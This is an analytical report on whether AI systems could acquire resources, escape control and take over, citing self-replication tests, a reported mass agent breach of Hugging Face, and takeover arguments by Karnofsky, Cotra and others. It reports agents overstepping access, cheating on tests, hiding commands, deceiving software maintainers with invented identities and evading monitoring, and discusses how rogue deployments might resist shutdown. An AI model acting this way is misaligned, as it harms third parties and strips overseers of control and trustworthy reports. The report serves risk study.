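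Later models did much better. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% for 2023 models to about 60% for the best 2025 models. It still considered a real-world attempt unlikely to succeed. One reason to agree is that an agent must complete every step. If replication took five steps and an agent had an independent 80% chance at each, it would complete all five about a third of the time. But the models behind the 60% figure are more than a year old, and their successors are considerably more capable.

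Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. The main criticism is that the test left out the difficult parts, such as obtaining a computer, paying for it and keeping the copy running while someone tries to remove it. The researchers told each system to replicate, on a machine that already held the model's files and could run a second copy. The system only had to find the files, duplicate them and start the duplicate, which is routine work for a system administrator.

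Others sometimes drop this distinction when they cite the result. Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, refer to earlier tests of whether agents can acquire resources and replicate themselves, then write that 11 of 32 systems "already possess this capability", although Pan and colleagues tested only self-replication.

Better measurements may be slow to arrive. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that researchers test more often for external dangers, such as malicious users, than for what an agent might do of its own accord.

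### Access to systems

Agents have obtained far more access than money. The largest known case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the breach without payment from OpenAI. Its president, Chris Painter, testified about the breach to a US Senate subcommittee in September, and METR published his testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

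Painter told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They also spent days trying to conceal how they had completed their tasks.

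The agents were trying to get a better result on the test, and had worked out a general way of cheating that would apply to any task in it. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, had instead expected to find that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Painter called the breach "just an offshoot" of the more ambitious project to cheat on the whole test.

OpenAI did not stop the attack while it was under way. Its staff learned of the breakout only when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agents stole no customer data, and both companies strengthened their safeguards, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later said that an agent had also reached accounts on four other online services, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed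 more services after Hugging Face incident*. In September, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI for an injunction to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

Other cases involved fewer agents:

- OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. The company knew about this for months before it became public.
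- OpenAI models that were supposed to look up public data broke into live systems and copied non-public records, according to Kovacs.
- Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company in a test environment. The model instead broke into a real company whose website used the same name, because a contractor had mistakenly given it internet access. Anthropic attributed three breaches by its own models to the same contractor's error.

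In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing incidents of AI agents going rogue under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The first six included misused credentials, hidden errors and files that models had moved online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In mid-October, the company disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

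These delays make it hard to say how much access agents have had in total. The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and at the hearing Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many others may never become public. A longer list of disclosures could mean that agents are misbehaving more, that companies are looking harder, or both.

None of the systems in these cases controls weapons, and most belong to software companies or hold records. A system that runs physical equipment would be closer to hard power. The closest example at the Senate hearing was a human attacker's use of an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial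 security company Dragos, told senators that AI was saving attackers time and lowering the skill they needed, but not necessarily inventing new kinds of attack.

### Human help

An AI without a body depends on people for anything physical and for permissions that software lacks. Agents have received help from people who knew they were helping an AI and seem to have needed little persuading. In the AI Village, an open-ended trial that the non-profit Sage began in 2025, agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first month. They later organised a story-reading event in a San Francisco park, which 23 people attended. In Project Vend, people restocked the shelves because the shop paid for their time.

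Agents have also sought help through deception, which is more worrying. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports on AISI tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which models directed "sustained, potentially harmful activity" at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to seek a maintainer's approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files to try to make them run harmful code. AISI, which found the agent through its own security alert, had never seen a model target real people in this way.

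In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), IST, a security policy institute, rated three of the summer's incidents, including this one, Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk. IST reasoned that frontier models had acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

The agent was strikingly persistent, but it only asked the maintainer to approve a piece of code, which was part of the maintainer's ordinary work. A soldier given an illegal order has more reason to hesitate, and usually has colleagues who would hear about it. Success at the kind of deception AISI studied would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could recruit people for violence.

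### Are these agents "rogue"?

Many people think the word "rogue" is misleading. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. The incidents partly support this objection. Meta's model did what its testers had told it to do, but to the wrong company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had set them. "Rogue" suggests that an agent has abandoned its task to follow its own plans, and draws attention away from the people who connected a test to the internet.

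Moody nevertheless finds it hard to describe the Hugging Face agents without using human terms. Although nobody had assigned them to do so, some agents pressed others to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful, and several that volunteered ended their runs early. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent disguised which command it was running, which nobody had assigned either.

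Cotra's assessment is much more alarming than Moody's. Six months earlier, the typical misbehaviour was an agent cheating on its own task. Compared with that, Cotra wrote, the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with agents taking over the AI company itself. Cotra was judging the agents' propensity, based on how many cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived people, and expects another jump of the same size to be enough to motivate a lasting rogue deployment.

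It seems best to consider the agents' motives separately from their abilities. The agents could have done what they did without wanting independence, so the incidents are poor evidence that they wanted it. But a company whose systems they entered was breached whatever their motives, and an agent with longer-term aims could use the same skills. The agents' abilities matter more than their motives for judging what an AI could obtain.

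### Could agents keep what they gain?

Nearly everything the agents obtained in these cases was temporary. To build up resources over months, an agent would have to keep operating while its developer looked for it. METR assessed this possibility shortly before the summer's incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them.

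METR grouped the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

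The agents were strongest on tasks where progress is easy to check, and could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which would matter for keeping stolen resources and fighting a war. METR's report documents 44 incidents of misbehaviour, such as agents cheating and overreaching, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

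The companies voluntarily gave METR unusual access, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and each could redact that information. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that the companies softened the main one.

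METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The Hugging Face breach suggests that by July agents could work together without their developer's monitoring catching them, since hundreds of them did so for days and OpenAI learned of it from the victim. The breach is weaker evidence about robustness, because METR had described a harder test in which agents must survive attempts to shut them down, and OpenAI was not trying to shut down a deployment it did not know about.

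*Sovereign Agents*, a report by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers AI agents that operate outside human control and aim at "open-ended, evolving survival". Its executive summary starts with the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment in the summer of 2026, but the report is concerned with a different kind of agent. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI that read the report to see whether the description fitted, the report's most quoted sentence is "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon". Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises the danger as agents that never stop, in contrast to ones that go wrong during a task.

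An agent that breaks rules to finish a task has no reason to continue afterwards, and it usually runs on computers that its developer controls. An agent that paid for its own computers might have no single owner who could switch off every copy. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), an earlier METR analysis, found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to a large scale, and concluded that authorities probably could not shut down a sufficiently competent population of them.

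An agent can sustain itself only if it earns at least as much as it costs to run. If a copy costs $20 a day and earns $15, it stops when its savings run out, but if it earns $25, it can continue indefinitely and save towards running another copy. The trials of shops and freelance work are therefore relevant to CNAS's argument, although none of them made an agent pay for its own chips. A small model like the one that copied itself on a personal computer can run almost anywhere, which makes it easier to hide, but it will struggle to compete with frontier models for paid work. A frontier model could earn more, but it would be harder to hide because it needs expensive chips in data centres, whose owners tend to know who their customers are.

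Agents that nobody could fully remove might still not be powerful. The Conficker computer worm appeared in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later, mostly doing nothing. Agents would be more adaptable than a worm and could use the time to improve their position. But compelling a government requires far more than surviving in scattered places, and agents conspicuous enough to do it would give the authorities a much better reason to find them.

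### Compared with the cost of a military

The United States spent $997 billion on its military in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (2025). That is nearly $32,000 a second, so the total cost of having humans do every project in the Remote Labor Index equals less than five seconds of US military spending.

Only extraordinary growth could narrow this gap. If an AI earned $59,000 in its first year and ten times as much in each year after that, its annual income would take a little over seven years to match American military spending. Well before then, it would be earning as much as the world's largest companies, and tax authorities, banks and competitors would have had many reasons to ask who owned it. It would also have to turn the money into factories, robots and weapons, which takes time even for states.

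The comparison applies mainly to an AI that has to build or buy its forces. An AI that took control of an existing arsenal would not need a defence budget, so the access that agents gained in 2026 is more relevant to that route than their earnings.

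## Could AI systems outnumber and out-produce human societies?

An AI's income could grow fast enough to pay for an army if the number of AI workers grew too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, bases an argument on this possibility in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He thinks AIs could defeat humanity even if each were only about as capable as a skilled person, because there could be so many of them. Earlier writers, including Bostrom, mostly imagined an AI so much cleverer than people that it could outwit any opponent or invent overwhelming weapons.

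Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The essay supposes that AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity and leaves aside why they would want to. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who can act on Earth only through the internet. Such a population would alarm most governments, even though its members could not travel to Earth.

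### Karnofsky's calculation

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model has enough chips to run a great many copies. To estimate how many, Karnofsky used figures from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecast when developers could afford to train an AI able to transform the economy. The figures are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Karnofsky assumes that:

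- one training run, around 2036, produces one system that can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely;
- the run takes 10³⁰ FLOP, about ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available by then;
- running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about a tenth of the report's central estimate;
- the copies can use as much computation as the training did.

The rest is division:

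10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number of copies may understate the labour available, since a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year and a full-time employee works about 2,000. At that rate, 317 million copies would work as many hours as roughly 1.4 billion employees.

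The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|
| None | 317 million |
| A copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 32 million |
| Training takes 10²⁹ FLOP | 32 million |
| Training takes 10³¹ FLOP | 3.2 billion |
| Training takes 10²⁷ FLOP | 317,000 |
| Training takes three months, and the same chips then run copies for a full year | 1.3 billion |

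Oddly, the more computation it takes to train an AI, the larger the estimated population of copies. This is why Karnofsky says that the report's central assumptions, under which human-level AI arrives later and takes more computation to train, would give an even larger population. By the same logic, a discovery that cut training computation to a tenth would also cut the estimated population to a tenth, even though the number of chips would be the same. The stock of chips is the real limit on the population, and training computation is only a rough guide to that stock.

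The row with 10²⁷ FLOP is closest to the present. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training, but informal estimates and the long-run trend both suggest that a leading model of 2026 took about that much. Karnofsky's assumption about the compute needed to run a model has proved more accurate. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes, so one that uses a trillion parameters at a time and writes 50 tokens a second needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The calculation then gives about 317,000 copies, comparable to the workforce of one very large company. Not all of them would be competent remote workers, since even Claude Fable 5.2 failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

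MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If that growth continues, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come in about 2031, five years earlier than Karnofsky assumed. But someone would have to pay for a thousand times as much computation as today's largest runs use, and the trend may not last another five years.

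Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent or buy more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks their number could soon reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

### Would the copies act together?

Three hundred million AI workers would threaten armed forces only if enough of them were on the same side. Many companies and governments will have AI, but Karnofsky argues that their systems will hold each other in check only if the AIs oppose one another. If the AIs share an interest in removing human control, the relevant comparison is between the strength of all AIs and that of all humans. They would probably have little trouble communicating, since they could email each other.

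The Hugging Face breach is some evidence about whether AI agents would cooperate. Hundreds of agents organised themselves without anyone telling them to, but most of those that OpenAI had launched did not join in. The ones that did were pursuing the same test score, and it is much easier to cooperate on that than on a plan for dividing up the world.

In the comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a post by Kokotajlo, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden debated whether rival AIs would collude. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and share the spoils. Davidson doubts it, because any one of them could inform on the others for a reward. The reward might not have to be large if the informer gained little from additional resources. Humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, while conspirators who plan to lie and break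 the law have little reason to trust each other. Davidson points out that revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win.

Finnveden agrees that people should try to offer such deals but thinks the odds that they would are less than even, even if offering a large share of future resources could prevent a takeover. People might also be unable to tell which AI was lying when several accused each other. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that people could never enforce a bargain with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping one. This objection is much weaker for the AIs in Karnofsky's calculation, which are no cleverer than the people they would bargain with. Investigators fairly often break up conspiracies of clever people, usually with help from a member.

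### Can people switch off the data centres?

AIs need chips and electricity, and people control the supply of both. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but it doesn't reassure him much. People will probably have built AI into most of the economy by then because it is profitable, and perhaps into robots and weapons too. The AIs could behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as most people do before a revolution. By that time, some might be running on property that human allies held for them, or on servers whose owners hadn't noticed anything wrong. Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of protected property could house a huge population of AIs.

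That last claim is doubtful because of the power required. A recent AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses about a kilowatt, including cooling. That is enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies at 100 watts each. All 317 million would need nearly 32 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. Better chips and algorithms would reduce this, but for now a population of that size could only run in big data centres with known owners. A much smaller population would need less power, but the argument from numbers would no longer apply to it.

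Even when the locations of the data centres are known, someone still has to decide to switch them off. OpenAI could have stopped its agents during the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff did not know the attack was happening. And if hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the same data centres, a government would hesitate to shut them all down on ambiguous evidence. A shutdown seems most useful early, when few people would suffer from it, but the evidence of danger would also be weakest then.

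Karnofsky thinks the problem would remain even if human-level AI were restricted to a small share of the world's computers, because anyone who could buy or rent the others, including an escaped AI, could still use them. Carl Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

### What more thinkers can't speed up

A large population of AIs would do a great deal of thinking, but many projects also involve waiting. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the engineer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) gives examples from running a company that makes a device about as complex as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, or a component fails after 20 minutes. A chip takes about three months to make, and a cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat, and a more intelligent customer would have to wait just as long.

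Suppose a project takes a year, with nine months of design work and three months of waiting for chips. If AIs do the design work 100 times faster, the project still takes just over three months, which is less than four times as fast. Making the AIs another 100 times faster would save only a few days. More workers couldn't shorten the wait for chips, but they could get more out of it by running many such projects side by side and ordering several versions of a chip at once.

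MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Even so, they think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI systems contribute about as much cognitive labour as humans, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

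Weapons development is probably among the slower fields, because engineers have to build prototypes, test them outdoors and repair what breaks, and then a factory has to produce thousands of working units. AI research is among the faster fields, since most of its experiments run on computers. It also has the best data on what AI workers add.

### AI research at twice the speed

Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

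The main public evidence that AI progress has accelerated is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

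Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers. The research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Military planning is one such task. On the other hand, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

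Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the extra labour the doubling implies. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone would require researchers to find them two to three times as fast. The trends MacAskill and Moorhouse describe give a similar answer. Better methods have brought a 9-fold gain a year and larger training runs a 4.5-fold gain, so methods account for about 60% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Methods alone would therefore have to advance about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace.

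Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a simple model, standard in economics, in which the two are equally important:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, researchers need four times the labour to go twice as fast and nine times as much to go three times as fast. Cotra estimates roughly ten times the labour, because ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

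Both sides can use this result. AI labour has made research much faster at a leading company, and Cotra notes that the effect could compound, because better models speed up the work on their successors. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the *AI 2027* team now expects an AI that can match an AI lab's researchers sometime in 2027. But doubling the pace took about ten times the labour in a field where experiments run on computers. In a field where experiments mattered more, so that discovery grew only with the fourth root of labour, ten times the labour would raise the pace by less than 80%. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million researchers therefore does not imply research 300 million times as fast.

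### Robots that build robots

An AI that had to build its own arsenal would need factories, mines and power stations. The "industrial explosion" is the hypothesis that these could multiply as copies of software do, though more slowly. Human labor currently limits how fast industry can grow, because new factories need workers and people take about 20 years to raise. If robots could do all the physical work, factories could make the workers too. Those robots would build more factories, which would make more robots, and output would keep doubling until materials, energy or land ran short.

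In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories using present-day physical technology could double in number about once a year. The third stage is much more speculative: molecular-scale machines might eventually double in number within days or weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect rapid technological progress to lead to explosive industrial growth.

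*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself about as quickly as a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars, which takes less than a year. The human economy takes about 20 years to double. The paper adds that plants and insects can double much faster, so physics permits doubling this fast.

The doubling time makes an enormous difference. Going from one million robots to one billion takes about ten doublings:

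| Doubling time | Time to go from one million robots to one billion |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 20 years | 200 years |

The comparison with a car factory is probably too generous. The factory buys its steel, chips, tyres, machine tools and electricity from elsewhere, and the cars it makes cannot build anything. An economy that reproduces itself has to copy the whole supply chain, including the slowest parts, such as mines and chip factories. Diverting output to other uses also slows growth. Robots and factories that could make their own equivalent in a year would take about 1.7 years to double if half their output went into weapons, repairs or goods for people.

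Doubling once a year would still transform the balance of power within a decade or two, faster than any past industrial revolution. But other countries would notice before then, and those with similar robots could also double each year.

*AI 2027* requires faster industrial growth. In its "race" ending, AIs that their American and Chinese developers wrongly trust make a deal with each other, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 takes control. By mid-2030, it is covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and it then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. Superhuman AI arrives in 2027 in this scenario. An industrial base that doubled annually from the end of that year would grow less than sixfold by mid-2030. To grow a thousandfold, it would have to double every three months. The growth rate estimated from present-day technology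 is too slow for this timeline, though converting existing factories would provide a larger starting point and the robots might improve as they multiplied.

Kokotajlo and colleagues presented these dates as uncertain. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### How much is a six-month lead worth?

If several groups have similar AI, none of them can easily out-produce the rest, so the argument from industry depends on how long a leader stays ahead. Faster research changes how much progress a lead represents. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both double their pace. The follower still reaches each milestone six months late, but those six months now contain as much progress as a year did before. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year it is ahead by a year and a half of progress at the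 old rate. METR studied only Anthropic in this depth, so we can't tell from its finding which of these is happening.

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive. If well-behaved AIs were defending the world against misaligned ones that were six months more advanced, the misaligned AIs might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage the defenders' preparations. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but expects that making an AI trustworthy would take a careful company longer than that. Davidson replied that six months matters much less when building physical infrastructure takes years.

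Davidson's point seems stronger if the AI has to build its forces. With a doubling time of one year, industrial capacity grows by only 41% in six months, and a rival that started six months later with the same technology would stay six months behind. Kokotajlo's worry is more serious if the AI could win with what already exists, because six months of software progress might give it a large advantage without any new factories. Cotra's concern about a single AI company's lead also relates to this second case.

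Governments would have to react within the same months. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how hard that could be by imagining the last century's technology arriving ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but ministers would still need time to read the advice and agree on a response.

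### Material, transport and detection

Critics often complain that takeover scenarios treat the physical part as an afterthought. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) objects that the scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how a misaligned superintelligence might arise, then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could surpass the best humans, and wants people to understand AI better before developing it much further.

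Kaveh attributes this to a bad analogy with chess. You can be confident that a much stronger chess player will beat you, even if you can't predict how, because both players start with the same pieces and every move takes effect at once. A real-world attack would have to overcome bad weather, late deliveries and broken parts, and its planner would lack information that no amount of thinking could supply. Kaveh objects that the scenarios treat the world like a computer that a clever enough intruder can hack, so that a superintelligence could duplicate global supply chains overnight or predict unpredictable events.

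Kaveh sees two main obstacles. A machine civilisation would need vast quantities of material, which would take a long time to haul around the globe. A coordinated worldwide attack would also need extensive preparations, which Kaveh thinks somebody would detect. Anson Ho of Epoch AI similarly argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters should think harder about what enormous construction projects require.

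Limited materials are a strong objection to the idea of covering the prairies with factories, but a weaker one to the idea of a robot army. A billion robots of 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3% of the nearly two billion tonnes of steel the world makes each year, so the amount of material alone would not prevent their construction. The scarce inputs would be motors, batteries, chips and the specialised machines that make these parts, and producing enough of them would take years.

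Detection matters mainly when AIs need to hide what they are doing. In *AI 2027*, most of the build-up happens in the open, because the companies and governments paying for it believe the AIs are loyal. Satellites would photograph every factory, and nobody would raise the alarm. Kaveh's point about detection applies more directly to the final attack, which a single early discovery could ruin, and to any AI that has to build without permission, which would face both obstacles at once.

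Kaveh is also arguing against human extinction, which would be much harder to achieve than military defeat. An AI could defeat a country's armed forces, or persuade them not to fight, while leaving almost everyone alive. It would face many of the same delays, but it would need far less material and would not have to reach every city on Earth.

### What if the defenders have AI too?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts most of the *AI 2027* timeline for the sake of argument but objects to its last step. In the essay that Kokotajlo reposted with replies, Buterin argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should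 be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

Buterin works through an example for disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission to a quarter. Telling people promptly that they are infected might cut it to a third of that, and modest improvements to immunity might divide it by another 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce transmission 18-fold:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

With these defences, a person who would otherwise infect 15 others infects about 0.8 on average, and the outbreak dies out. Buterin calls these figures rough and does not promise that people would come through such an attack well. The defences are meant to make the attack's success uncertain, because an AI already in a strong position has a lot to lose if it tries and fails. In Carlsmith's framework, they lower the chance of success and so make cooperation the better choice.

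The argument rests on three conditions, which Buterin states openly:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- That AI cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them.
- It does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments buy over the next few years. On the second, he expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, since developers could use the same tools as attackers to find flaws before releasing their software. His main evidence is that bugs per thousand lines of code have fallen, based on figures an AI tool compiled from published sources, and he admits that many security experts are less optimistic. On the third, people could use their own AI assistants to check what a persuasive AI tells them. These assistants would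 not have to be as clever as the persuader, and they would matter most for politicians, officials and engineers.

Kokotajlo answers that the helpful second AI might not exist. Kokotajlo imagines that by 2028 the leading companies would have absorbed their rivals, become their partners or driven them out of business, although the published race ending leaves this open. Almost all the AIs that could design the filters and sensors would then be the misaligned ones or their derivatives. They could produce plenty of impressive defensive technology but neglect whatever would stop them. Kokotajlo expects that a few employees would suspect this and fail to convince the rest. Another commenter, abramdemski, adds that Buterin's picture requires many independent AIs, and that even thousands of companies might end up with similar AIs if they used similar methods and data.

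Davidson is more hopeful about catching sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson concedes that a company might not bother. Finnveden thinks the check would have a substantial effect if the whole company insisted on it.

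Good defences might also not be enough. Kokotajlo points out that France could protect its power grid and networks perfectly and still face an army of robots and drones built in both the United States and China. France would then need a comparable industrial base or a credible deterrent. Kokotajlo concedes that reality would probably be less tidy than the scenario, perhaps "more like a messy war" than a single clean strike, and that defenders would have a better chance if powerful AI took longer to arrive.

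Buterin concludes that if the greatest danger is one AI far ahead of all the others, helping a well-meaning company win the race could make everyone less safe, and spreading AI more widely could make them safer. Many AI safety researchers resist this conclusion. Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI is dangerous but would rather governments regulated development together. Spreading the technology protects people only if some of the competing AIs are trustworthy, and Kokotajlo doubts that companies in a race will take the time to build trustworthy ones.

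## Could an AI gain control of forces that humans have built?

An AI that took over an existing arsenal would avoid most of the delays of building one. But someone would first have to put enough of that arsenal under AI control, and governments have obvious reasons not to. Cotra argues that they may do it anyway, because their rivals will leave them little choice. Steckler thinks the US armed forces, at least, are too large, too slow to change and too disconnected from the internet for this to happen soon.

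### Relying on AI for protection from AI

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that people will need AI to defend against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find and patch flaws quickly enough, now that AI can discover so many of them. Auditors may come to need it to catch fraud that AI commits faster and at greater volume, and ordinary people may need it to filter propaganda. The problem is most serious for armies. If AI-run forces can beat forces run by people, each country has to match its rivals, until every military depends wholly on AI to protect it from the others' AI.

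In this account, governments give up control without intending to. Each responds sensibly to what its rivals have done, and would be weaker if it held back.

Cotra thinks the result would be extremely precarious. Developers are likely to train these systems in broadly similar ways, so if training gives one military's AI an incentive to undermine human control, it may well give the others the same incentive. American and Chinese military AIs could then cooperate against both governments without sharing a goal, as they do in *AI 2027*. Davidson's doubts about whether conspiring AIs could trust each other apply here too.

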